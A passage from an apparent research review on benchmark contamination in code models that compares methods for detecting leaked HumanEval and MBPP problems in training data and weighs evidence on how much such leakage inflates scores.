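In the `sum_to_n` pair, the longest run of words that the two task descriptions share is "1 to n". To catch it, a filter would have to match runs of three words, and it would then flag huge numbers of unrelated examples. Matton and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem with the instructions "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb", which differ by one word but need completely different programs.

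Riddell and colleagues used a more tolerant comparison. They compared each reference solution with every stretch of code of the same length and counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, known as the edit distance. They then took the 500 closest matches and compared their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its variable names. A program with renamed variables still matches, but one that uses a loop where the reference calls `sum` may not.

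Code written for another purpose can also resemble a benchmark solution. For an MBPP problem about checking whether all numbers in a list are different, the search found a function in The Stack that checks whether a graph is "simple". The function and the MBPP solution both compare the length of a list with the length of the corresponding set, and their structural similarity was 93 out of 100. A model could learn the solution from that function.

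### Comparing embeddings

Embedding similarity compares meaning rather than wording. The embedding model produces a vector a for the test problem and a vector b for the training example, and the software computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the texts are, and the software flags every pair above a chosen threshold. It misses duplicates if the threshold is high and flags unrelated examples if it is low. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. Yang and colleagues used 0.9 for one model and 0.6 for another.

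Examples from Yu and colleagues show that the range of useful similarity thresholds can be narrow. On their scale, the Evol-CodeAlpaca version of `make_a_pile` scored 94.4, but a Ruby function that adds up warehouse stock scored 83.2 against the same problem. Yu and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by removing the three nearest neighbours of every test problem from the Evol-CodeAlpaca data. This method deletes harmless examples when a problem has no duplicates and misses some duplicates when it has more than three.

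### Searching first, then asking a model

Yang and colleagues' software uses embeddings to retrieve the k training examples most similar to each test problem. A strong language model such as GPT-4 then judges whether each example is a reworded version of the problem. The retrieval step makes this affordable because, with k = 1, the model judges only 164 of the roughly 3.3 million possible pairs of HumanEval problems and CodeAlpaca examples.

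The count of 21 problems comes from a run with k = 1. If the nearest example was a different task and the second-nearest was a duplicate, the run missed the duplicate. The count also doesn't show how many duplicates each problem has.

To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues built sets of 200 pairs, half real duplicates and half random. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates) with recall (the share of duplicates that the method flags). A perfect score is 1.

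| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in Python | Translated to C | Translated to JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Embeddings from Multi-QA BERT | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Search and judge | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The judge's score of 0.995 on reworded Python problems corresponds to one mistake in 200 pairs, while 10-gram matching found none of the duplicates. Both results probably exaggerate the difference between the methods. Rewording is repeated whenever a detector such as n-gram overlap still matches the problem, so the 10-gram score of 0 largely reflects how the pairs were made. The judge's test was easy because random pairs of problems usually differ obviously, whereas in a real dataset it would have to classify near misses.

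Di and colleagues made a harder test by pairing problems from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench with examples from CodeAlpaca, Evol-CodeAlpaca and the OSS-Instruct data. They kept only pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.5 and labeled 540 of them by hand. Of these, 29 were functionally identical, 108 were nearly identical, 128 were based on shared logic and 275 were unrelated.

Their own method, TRACER, first has a model rewrite every task description in a standard format. It then uses embeddings to discard dissimilar pairs, has a model assign one of the four labels to each remaining pair, and drops trivial tasks. In classifying pairs simply as contaminated or not, TRACER reached an F1 of 0.92, which was 42 to 217% higher than three earlier methods, including Yang and colleagues' judge running on GPT-5. None of the three therefore scored above about 0.65.

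Different definitions of contamination explain part of this gap. Di and colleagues counted shared logic as contamination, so a task like finding the longest string matches one that also breaks ties alphabetically. The earlier judge is meant to detect reworded versions of the same problem, and under that definition it would be correct to reject many of these pairs.

### Membership inference

When a developer doesn't publish the training data, researchers can only examine the model. Membership inference tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. A simple version uses perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model:

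perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability the model gave to token t. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. A low perplexity may mean the model has memorised the text, but simple code is also predictable, and most HumanEval solutions are simple.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine perplexity with other signals in *Keep Evaluation Fair*. They fine-tune a "shadow" model on some benchmark problems and hold back others, so they know which ones it has seen. The shadow model then writes five programs for each problem. They record each program's perplexity, its similarity to the reference solution by two measures, and whether it passes the tests. They also compute embeddings of the code. They train a classifier on these features to separate seen problems from unseen ones, then apply it to the suspect model.

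They report the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen seen problem above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. On HumanEval, their classifier scored between 0.94 and 0.98 for four small models. Perplexity alone scored between 0.13 and 0.78. At 0.13, it usually ranked the unseen problems higher.

These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers fine-tuned the models on exact benchmark problems, with 20 passes over the data. Each HumanEval result is also based on only about 41 seen and 41 unseen problems. A model that met one reworded problem among CodeAlpaca's 20,000 examples, in a run of three passes, would show much weaker signs of having seen it. In a more realistic test, the classifier identified over 65% of 108 APPS benchmark problems known to be in StarCoder-7B's training data. Anyone can search CodeAlpaca directly, so membership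 inference is more useful for base models whose training data is secret.

### Searching all of a model's instruction data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search on the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They embedded all of its instruction-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text. For each benchmark problem, they took the 100 closest matches from each of five datasets. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the matches and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs that Flash had flagged.

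Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces had at least one semantic duplicate. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Its reference solution uses a stack, while the duplicate in Olmo 3's data solves the same task with recursion.

The 100% figure is less surprising given that the judges had up to 500 chances per problem to find a duplicate. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly labeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. Even a 1% error rate over 500 pairs would almost always produce at least one false match. But errors can't explain the whole result. About 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate as their top match, and around 40% of the pairs sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates.

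The definition of a duplicate was also broader than the one Yang and colleagues used. A training example counted if it posed a more general task than the test problem or supplied the key idea for solving it. Because of this difference, the deeper search and the far larger dataset, the 100% for MBPP in Olmo 3 is not comparable to the 12.8% for HumanEval in CodeAlpaca. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't search for duplicates of HumanEval problems, but these are similar to MBPP's, so I expect many of them have duplicates too.

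They then ran developers' filters on the pairs they had found. The table shows the share of MBPP pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | Pairs removed |
|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.04% |
| Code-clone detection | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, threshold 0.8 | 0.20% |
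| All filters combined, including one not shown | 0.57% |

Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated the data, so these pairs had survived a filter. Filters would catch more than 0.57% of all leaked problems, because those include exact copies. But the low figure does mean that running more filters of the same kind on a cleaned dataset removes almost none of the leaked problems that remain.

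Removing every semantic duplicate would also remove useful training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. For the 257 problems in the test set they used, that could add up to 10% of the data, or less if the same examples duplicate several problems. Much of the removed data would be ordinary beginner programming, which a code model is supposed to learn.

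### Base models that recite HumanEval

Cleaning the fine-tuning data doesn't help with problems that the base model has already learned. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four recent base models in November 2026. They gave each model three solved HumanEval problems and a fourth to solve, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They checked whether the extra text contained HumanEval problems that were not in the prompt.

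After solving HumanEval/66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their reference solutions. It reproduced the misspelling "examble" in problem 67. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced the same problem with the same misspelling. Such output is much stronger evidence of leakage than low perplexity or a similar exercise in a dataset, because a model can't reproduce a whole docstring and its typo through programming skill alone.

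Qin and colleagues counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete prompt and the complete reference solution. They ignored differences in case and spacing. The table also shows how many prompts the models reproduced, whether or not they reproduced the solution.

| Base model | Prompt and solution recited | Prompt recited | HumanEval score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
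| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 3.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 78.0% | 98.8% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 22.0% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 18.9% | 88.7% | 82.6% |

ERNIE also recited 98.8% of the prompts in HumanEval+, but only 6.1% with that benchmark's reference solutions, many of which differ from OpenAI's. It had apparently memorised the original solutions. This may be partly why it scored 100% on HumanEval but 84.8% on HumanEval+, whose tests reject some of OpenAI's faulty solutions. Memorisation can't be the only reason for such gaps, since Hy3-preview-Base recited few solutions and still scored 11 points lower on HumanEval+.

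### What the Anti-Hack score measures

The Anti-Hack score is the benchmark score after marking every leaked problem as wrong:

Anti-Hack = (problems solved that did not leak) / (all problems)

ERNIE solved all 164 problems, but 158 had leaked. That leaves six, and 6/164 is 3.7%.

This is a floor because it assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked problem without having memorised it, which is certainly too harsh. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score on MBPP was 83.6%, the highest of the four models. A model with that score can surely write more than six of HumanEval's mostly easy functions, but we can't determine how many from HumanEval. Scoring only the six problems that ERNIE didn't recite would give 100%, but six problems are too few for a reliable score.

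The floor also depends on how reliably the test detects leaked problems. Qin and colleagues note that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data was clean. A model may know a problem without reciting it in this test, and the test doesn't count reworded versions. If reciting the prompt is enough for a problem to count as leaked, DeepSeek's Anti-Hack score falls from 67.8% to 60.1% and Hy3's from 82.6% to 71.6%.

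### What this does to a before-and-after comparison

Leakage in the base model affects both scores in a fine-tuning experiment, so one might expect it to cancel out. It does so only if fine-tuning leaves the model's recall of the leaked problems unchanged. Suppose that 64 of the 164 problems leaked into a base model's training data, and that fine-tuning gives these invented results:

| | Leaked problems solved (of 64) | Other problems solved (of 100) | pass@1 |
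|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 30 | 42.7% |
| Tuned model | 56 | 30 | 52.4% |

The score rises by 9.8 points, but the tuned model is no better on the problems it hadn't seen. Fine-tuning may have made its output less random, so that it completes memorised solutions more reliably.

Contamination can also hide the gains from fine-tuning. The base model memorised the plain HumanEval prompt, but an instruction template surrounds that prompt with other text and may rewrite it. If the tuned model then recalls fewer solutions, its score falls even if its programming has improved. A model that starts at 100%, like ERNIE, can only keep the same score or drop.

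Leakage in the base model can also hide the effect of contamination in the fine-tuning data. A researcher might remove the 21 flagged problems from CodeAlpaca, train again, and get the same score. That could mean the duplicates had no influence, or that the base model could already solve those problems because it was trained on copies from GitHub.

Researchers can run the recitation test on any open base model before they fine-tune it. With the settings Qin and colleagues used, the test takes four outputs of 1,024 tokens for each of the 164 problems. Researchers can then report the gain separately for recited problems and for the rest, although both estimates are noisier because each group is smaller. If the base model's training data is public, as with Olmo 3, they can also search it for reworded versions of the problems, which the recitation test would miss.

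## How much does contamination raise the score, and do the gains carry over to new problems?

Training on reworded versions of all 164 HumanEval problems can more than double a model's score. Ordinary instruction data contains far fewer duplicates of these problems, and removing the ones that software can find lowers the score by a few points on average. Researchers disagree about how much of the extra score comes from memorisation and how much comes from skill that carries over to new problems.

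### Training on reworded test problems

Yang and colleagues measured the extreme case of contamination by fine-tuning two sizes of CodeLlama on altered versions of HumanEval's problems, then testing both models on the originals. They rewrote the problems with different names, coding styles and implementations, and also translated them into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java.

| Training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
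|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Problems translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Problems translated into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Problems reworded in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| The test set itself | 100% | 100% |

With reworded Python problems, the smaller model went from 54 solved problems to 111 and the larger one from 59 to 133. The paper compares these scores with GPT-4, which it lists at 67.0%. (The EvalPlus study measured GPT-4 at 88.4%, so the comparison depends on the version and the harness.)

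A reworded problem still helps a model less than an exact copy does. The smaller model failed 53 problems whose reworded versions it had trained on, and the larger one failed 31. Training on reworded problems worked better on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 28.7% to 95.3%. One reason may be that a reworded mathematics problem has the same numerical answer as the original, so a model can succeed by recalling that number, while on HumanEval it has to write a working function.

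The C versions added only 12 to 13 points, presumably because the model had to translate the C solution back into Python. Using all five languages added much more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mixture helps a model learn that the translated and original programs do the same thing. The mixture also contained each problem five times, which may have been just as important.

### The dose in CodeAlpaca

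In that experiment, the training data consisted entirely of rewritten HumanEval problems. In CodeAlpaca, the search described earlier flagged duplicates of 21 HumanEval problems among 20,000 examples, or about 0.1% of the data.

Those duplicates can directly raise a score by at most 21 problems, or 12.8 percentage points, and only if the base model fails all 21 and the tuned model solves them all. A more realistic estimate is about seven problems, or 4.3 points. It assumes that the base model already solves a third of the 21, about the rate at which CodeLlama 7B solves HumanEval as a whole, and so fails 14. Training only on reworded problems gave CodeLlama 7B a net gain of 57 problems, about half of the 110 it had failed, and half of 14 is seven.

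The true effect is probably smaller still, because CodeAlpaca's dose is much weaker and some of its duplicates are very easy.

The 12.8-point limit applies only to direct effects on the flagged problems. The search could have missed duplicates of other problems. Training on duplicates of some problems may also help a model solve the rest of the benchmark, and counting duplicates doesn't show how large that gain could be.

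### Removing leaked examples

Another way to measure the effect is to remove the leaked examples and train again. Wang, He and colleagues did this with three instruction datasets, using Llama-3-8B as the base model. They measured the overlap with HumanEval using what they call the Test Leakage Indicator (TLI):

TLI = (1/N) Σ_t max_r |G(t) ∩ G(r)| / |G(t)|

Here t is one of the N test problems, r is a training example, and G(x) is the set of n-grams in x. For each test problem, the software finds the training example that contains the largest share of the problem's n-grams. The index is the average of these shares. If a problem has 50 n-grams and the closest training example contains 10 of them, its share is 20%.

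An index value of 40% could mean that the dataset contains exact copies of 40% of the problems and nothing like the others, or that every problem shares 40% of its phrases with some training example, so the index doesn't show how many problems leaked.

Most of the datasets they examined had an index of around 5%. They removed matching examples from the three datasets with the highest values until those also fell to about 5%.

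| Dataset | TLI | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codefuse Evol-Instruct | 8.9% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 13.5% |
| The same, cleaned | 4.8% | 59.1% | 53.7% | 12.3% |
| Magicoder Evol-Instruct | 43.2% | 68.3% | 64.0% | 15.3% |
| The same, cleaned | 4.9% | 65.9% | 59.8% | 13.0% |
| Code-Feedback | 30.5% | 64.0% | 57.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, cleaned | 4.6% | 56.7% | 51.8% | 14.8% |

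(The paper's text puts all three datasets above 30%, but its own table gives 8.9% for Codefuse Evol-Instruct.)

Wang, He and colleagues conclude that cleaning the training data significantly lowered HumanEval scores and left LiveCodeBench scores almost unchanged, as one would expect if the removed examples had helped only by leaking the test. Only Code-Feedback clearly shows this pattern. After cleaning removed 3.4% of its examples, the model trained on the remaining data solved 12 fewer HumanEval problems, while its LiveCodeBench score rose by a point.

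With the other two datasets, the model solved three and four fewer HumanEval problems after cleaning, which could easily be chance. With Magicoder Evol-Instruct, its LiveCodeBench score also fell, from 15.3% to 13.0%. That is about as many points as it lost on HumanEval, and a much larger share of the starting score. Removing leaked HumanEval problems should not have caused this, because they should not have helped with new contest problems. The cleaning may have removed useful examples along with the leaked ones, or the second training run may have turned out a little worse by chance. Training on a copy of the dataset with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed would help tell these explanations apart.

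Cleaning the training data lowered the score by an average of 3.9 points on HumanEval and less than one point on LiveCodeBench. Even the 7.3-point drop for Code-Feedback is slightly below the 8 points typically needed to distinguish a real difference from chance in a paired comparison, although chance differences may be smaller between two models trained on nearly the same data.

These figures probably understate the total effect of contamination, because n-gram cleaning misses most reworded problems. CodeAlpaca has the lowest index in the paper's leakage table, 3.4%, despite its 21 flagged problems.

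### A gain that stopped at HumanEval

Researchers can also test a model on unpublished problems instead of cleaning the training data. Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere created the 161 problems mentioned earlier for this purpose and called the set LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems). The annotators, who all had experience of competitive programming, wrote the problems from scratch or took inspiration from textbooks that were not freely available online. They were not allowed to copy exercises from websites or language models. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals for being unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

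Adding Evol-Instruct data to the fine-tuning of one of Cohere's Command R models raised its HumanEval score by 9 points and its MBPP score by 2, but did not change its LBPP score. If the data had made the model generally better at writing short Python functions, all three scores should have risen.

LBPP is harder than HumanEval, which may explain part of this result. The annotators were also asked for problems that a strong internal model could not solve. If that model was related to Command R, this would have excluded many problems on which a modest improvement would show. The model still had room to improve, since its released version scored 35% on LBPP. But with 161 problems, the score could stay the same even if the true gain was several points.

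MBPP's problems are also simple, so difficulty can't explain the small gain there. The WaveCoder comparison showed the same imbalance between HumanEval and MBPP. Evol-Instruct data seems to suit HumanEval better, possibly because of leaked problems, a similar style of task, or both.

### Memorising answers and learning a type of problem

A model that has trained on a test problem may have memorised the answer or learned something that also helps with similar problems. To separate the two, Spiesberger and colleagues split MBPP in half and fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B on exact or semantic duplicates of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning and answers for the training examples. The researchers then tested the model on both halves, and on HumanEval as a control to see whether any gain extended to a related benchmark.

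| Training data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

(The 46.4% in the first row is the baseline for both halves.)

The model trained on exact duplicates showed a pattern of memorisation, gaining 16.6 points on the problems it had trained on but only 2.4 on the others. Its HumanEval score fell by 6.1 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

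With semantic duplicates, the model gained about half as much on the seen problems (8.7 points) but nearly as much on the unseen ones (7.2 points). Its HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points. The model had apparently learned something about solving short Python exercises, since memorised answers to one half of MBPP would help little on the other half or on HumanEval.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to unseen problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They expected this pattern but found an exception on HumanEval, which they call surprising. The semantic duplicates may have taught a useful general skill. Alternatively, HumanEval and MBPP may contain exercises so similar that some duplicates of MBPP problems also duplicate HumanEval problems. In that case, HumanEval is a poor control and part of its gain also comes from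 contamination.

A better answer format is a less likely explanation, because the exact duplicates also came with answers by Claude Opus 4.5 and did not raise the HumanEval score. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates made little difference either, so the general topic of the examples was not enough to raise the score much.

Chance may account for some of the 11.7 points. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of almost 4 points, so if the scores are independent, the gain is a little over two standard errors of the difference. The 17.8-point gap between exact and semantic duplicates is more than three. Olmo 3's original training data also contained duplicates of every MBPP problem, which may have reduced the effect of the new ones.

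The results were different again on two reasoning benchmarks. On MuSR, a set of story-based problems, exact and semantic duplicates both raised accuracy by about 20 points on seen and unseen problems. A control benchmark stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance on it before and after. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact duplicates helped but semantic duplicates barely did, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The effect of duplicates depends a lot on the benchmark, and the MBPP experiment is a much better guide to HumanEval than the other two.

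Memorised solutions can also hurt performance when a task changes. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) took coding problems, changed one key element of the logic in each reference solution, and generated a new prompt to match. The new task looks like the old one but needs a different program. A model that relies on memory tends to return a program close to the old solution and fails.

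The paper's Harmful Memorization Index combines similarity to the old solution with the drop in performance. On MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, supervised fine-tuning, the kind used with CodeAlpaca, made models more accurate on the original tasks but could also raise the index substantially on tasks held out from training. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, gave a better balance between accuracy and harmful memorisation. A model that scores higher after fine-tuning may therefore also be more likely to repeat a solution it already knows when a new problem needs a different one.

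### A more realistic dose

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a level of contamination closer to what they had found in real training data. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples and, separately, on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR problems. Each of 125 problems had four duplicates in the training data, while another 125 problems had none. The table shows how much higher the contaminated models scored than the clean ones after ten passes over the data.

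| Base model | Seen problems | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All six differences are statistically significant, so a dataset can inflate scores even on test problems that it doesn't duplicate. The Olmo result is the least convincing because, after five passes, the contaminated and clean versions were indistinguishable on unseen problems. Part of the later gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

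On unseen problems, exact duplicates had about the same effect as semantic duplicates for the two Qwen models, but gave Olmo no gain. A filter that removes only exact copies could therefore leave much of the contamination in place.

The model still trained on duplicates much more often than it would with CodeAlpaca. Duplicates made up 5% of the training data, compared with about 0.1% of CodeAlpaca. With four duplicates and ten passes, the model trained on a version of each seen problem 40 times, whereas a three-pass run on CodeAlpaca would repeat a single duplicate only three times. MuSR also has nothing to do with programming, so these gains can't be used to estimate the effect on HumanEval.

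Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the more basic objection that it may not matter whether a model generalises far beyond its training data. Developers may reasonably try to include every common task in training, and the models can be useful even if their generalisation is shallow. Someone who wants a model to write short, familiar Python functions would benefit from a CodeAlpaca example that resembles a HumanEval problem. The objection is weaker when a researcher uses the score as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

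### Studies that found less effect

The strongest evidence against a large distortion comes from Riddell and colleagues. They tested base models from three families, removed every HumanEval problem whose reference solution fully matched something in the model's training data, and found that the ranking of models stayed the same. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

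| Model | HumanEval | Without matched problems | Matched problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 30.5% | 22.6% | 20 of 31 |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | 14.6% | 8.3% | 12 of 20 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.8% | 4.2% | 10 of 20 |

The order is the same in both columns, but all three scores fell a lot. Pythia solved half of the problems that had a match in its training data and only 4% of the rest.

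Much of this difference could be due to difficulty, since short, obvious solutions are easier to write and more likely to have a match. Riddell and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking how models trained on one dataset did on problems with matches in the other. On MBPP, Pythia and CodeGen-NL generally did worse on the problems with matches in StarCoderBase's training data, so those problems don't seem to have been easier. On HumanEval, the matched problems for the two datasets overlap so much that the same check is not very informative.

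Three models are also too few to show that contamination leaves rankings intact, especially when the top two start 16 points apart. Riddell and colleagues say that a general conclusion may need more models. They left out instruction-tuned models because the effect of instruction data would have been hard to separate from that of the original training data, so their ranking result doesn't apply directly to models trained on CodeAlpaca. Even among their three models, some gaps shrank. On MBPP, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia fell from 23.8 points to 13.9 after they removed all problems with closely similar code in the training data.

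Very uneven leakage can change the ranking of base models. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked recited problems as wrong, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first to last among four models on the average of 20 benchmarks. That adjustment is too harsh to give a true ranking, but it shows how much ERNIE's lead depended on leaked problems.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, found no significant effect from several kinds of contamination. They studied code generation, translation between programming languages, and code summarisation, and distinguished four cases:

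| What the training data contained | Effect on LLaMA and StarCoder |
|---|---|
| Only the test inputs | None detected |
| Only the correct outputs | None detected |
| Inputs and outputs, but not together | None detected |
| Inputs paired with their outputs | Scores 4 to 17% higher |

Here the last row gives relative differences on two measures of text similarity.

These results contradict the experiments with duplicates less than they first seem to. Each CodeAlpaca example pairs an instruction with an answer, so a duplicate of a HumanEval problem belongs in the last row, where there was an effect. Code that contains a HumanEval solution without its description would belong in the second row.

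Yang, Lin and colleagues also used different measures. They scored outputs with BLEU and METEOR, which compare the text with a reference answer, and did not run the code. To make uncontaminated versions of the test for LLaMA and StarCoder, they renamed functions and variables, for example from `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`. A model that has memorized the original names gets a higher text score even if its program is no more likely to work.

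In experiments on the order of training, they pretrained two much smaller models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch on data that included the test examples, then fine-tuned them on up to 100,000 clean examples for 50 passes. After that, even paired contamination had no significant effect. When they skipped the fine-tuning, GPT-2's BLEU scores were on average 54% higher with contamination than without it. The extensive fine-tuning had apparently overwritten what GPT-2 had memorised.

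A short run on CodeAlpaca probably wouldn't do the same to a modern base model, since the run involves far less training and the model is dozens of times larger. CodeAlpaca's own duplicates are in the last stage of training, so no later training overwrites them.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that leaked problems always inflate scores. It measures how much small changes to the prompts affect a model's performance, since a model that relies on memory should be more sensitive to them. The advantage from memorisation was unexpectedly low on CVE-Fixes and Defects4J, two widely used benchmarks that researchers had suspected of leaking. This result may not hold for HumanEval, because both benchmarks consist of real software faults, which are longer and more complicated than HumanEval problems and may be harder to memorise.

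Studies disagree mostly because they changed and measured different things. Contamination has a large effect when the training data pairs test problems with their solutions and repeats them many times near the end of training. The effect is small or undetectable when problems and solutions appear separately, when the exposure comes early in training, or when the only measure is whether one model still beats a much weaker one.

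### Do fine-tuned models keep their lead on new problems?

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, compared models' scores on HumanEval+ with their scores on easy problems from recent programming contests. The correlation was only moderate, at 0.72, and the models formed two groups. Base models and closed commercial models did about equally well on both sets of problems. The other group, mainly fine-tuned open models, did much better on HumanEval+ than on the contest problems.

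The clearest example was the instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter code model, which scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy contest problems. A Magicoder model with 6.7 billion parameters beat Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but did considerably worse on the contest problems.

Jain and colleagues interpret this as possible overfitting to HumanEval. They also suggest that the training data for open models lacks variety, which would produce the same two groups even if no problems had leaked. Many synthetic datasets consist largely of short, self-contained functions like HumanEval's, so models trained on them are trained less on reading long contest problems and handling their input.

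Fine-tuning still improved scores on the new problems:

| Fine-tuned model | LiveCodeBench score | Gain over its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 28.3% | 8.2 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B Instruct | 23.6% | 7.3 points |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 21.0% | 9.5 points |

Phind-CodeLlama gained fewer points over its base model, CodeLlama-34B, on LiveCodeBench than the 24.4 it gained on HumanEval+ in the EvalPlus study. But its relative gain was larger on LiveCodeBench, where it nearly doubled the base model's score, than on HumanEval+, where it scored a little over one and a half times as high. Point gains tend to be smaller on harder benchmarks, so a smaller gain doesn't by itself show that the HumanEval improvement was false.

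LiveCodeBench records each problem's release date, which allows a more direct test for leakage. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter models did much worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode released after August 2023, just before the models were released. The base model's score fell from about 60% on problems from May to about 0% on those from September. Jain and colleagues saw no comparable fall on problems from another site, AtCoder, so the drop probably reflects leaked LeetCode problems more than a general change in difficulty. They therefore compared models using only problems released from September 2023 onwards. This protects the comparison from leaked contest problems, but it doesn't show whether HumanEval leaked too.

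Results on LBPP are more reassuring about HumanEval. Matton and colleagues tested 28 models and found a strong correlation between scores on the two benchmarks. The rank correlation, calculated from their published ranks, is 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order, though some models moved several places.

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
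| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 40% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 53% | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 34% | 8 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B Instruct | 73% | 39% | 14 | 10 |

Matton and colleagues contrast these changes with the stable rankings that Riddell and colleagues found, and suggest that they may be a sign of overfitting. Some of the changes mean very little. The models ranked 8th to 14th on HumanEval are within 4 points of each other, so a difference of a few problems could reorder all of them. Mistral Large's fall is harder to dismiss, because the model scored 4 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval and 14 points lower on LBPP.

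DeepSeek-Coder, a fine-tuned open model, moved up four places on LBPP, although models of this type had looked overfitted on LiveCodeBench. LBPP keeps HumanEval's format and changes the problems, whereas LiveCodeBench changes both. The weaker correlation on LiveCodeBench may therefore partly reflect how well each model solves contest problems.

EvoEval tests transfer by changing the HumanEval problems. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite the problems and checked the results by hand. One original problem is to count the vowels in a string. In its "subtle" variant, only lowercase vowels count, so a memorised solution fails. Other variants add requirements, set the task in an unusual story, combine two problems, or supply helper functions.

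Across 51 models, scores on these variants were on average 39.4% lower, in relative terms, than on HumanEval. The drop for individual models ranged from 19.6% to 47.7%, and the rankings changed considerably. Most of the average drop is weak evidence of contamination, because several of the variants are deliberately harder. The strongest models solved close to 85% of HumanEval but only about half of the problems in the variants with added requirements, and a model that had never seen HumanEval would also score lower on those.

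The differences between models and the effects of smaller changes to the problems are more informative. Xia and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were particularly sensitive to rewording and subtle changes, and that their scores fell more than those of their base versions. This fits the idea that tuning made them better at familiar problems than at slight variants of those problems. The test format may have contributed, since the base models completed a function while the tuned models wrote a whole solution from an instruction.

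Current models also lose points when familiar tasks change. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated MaxxBench, an experiment that alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be slightly harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

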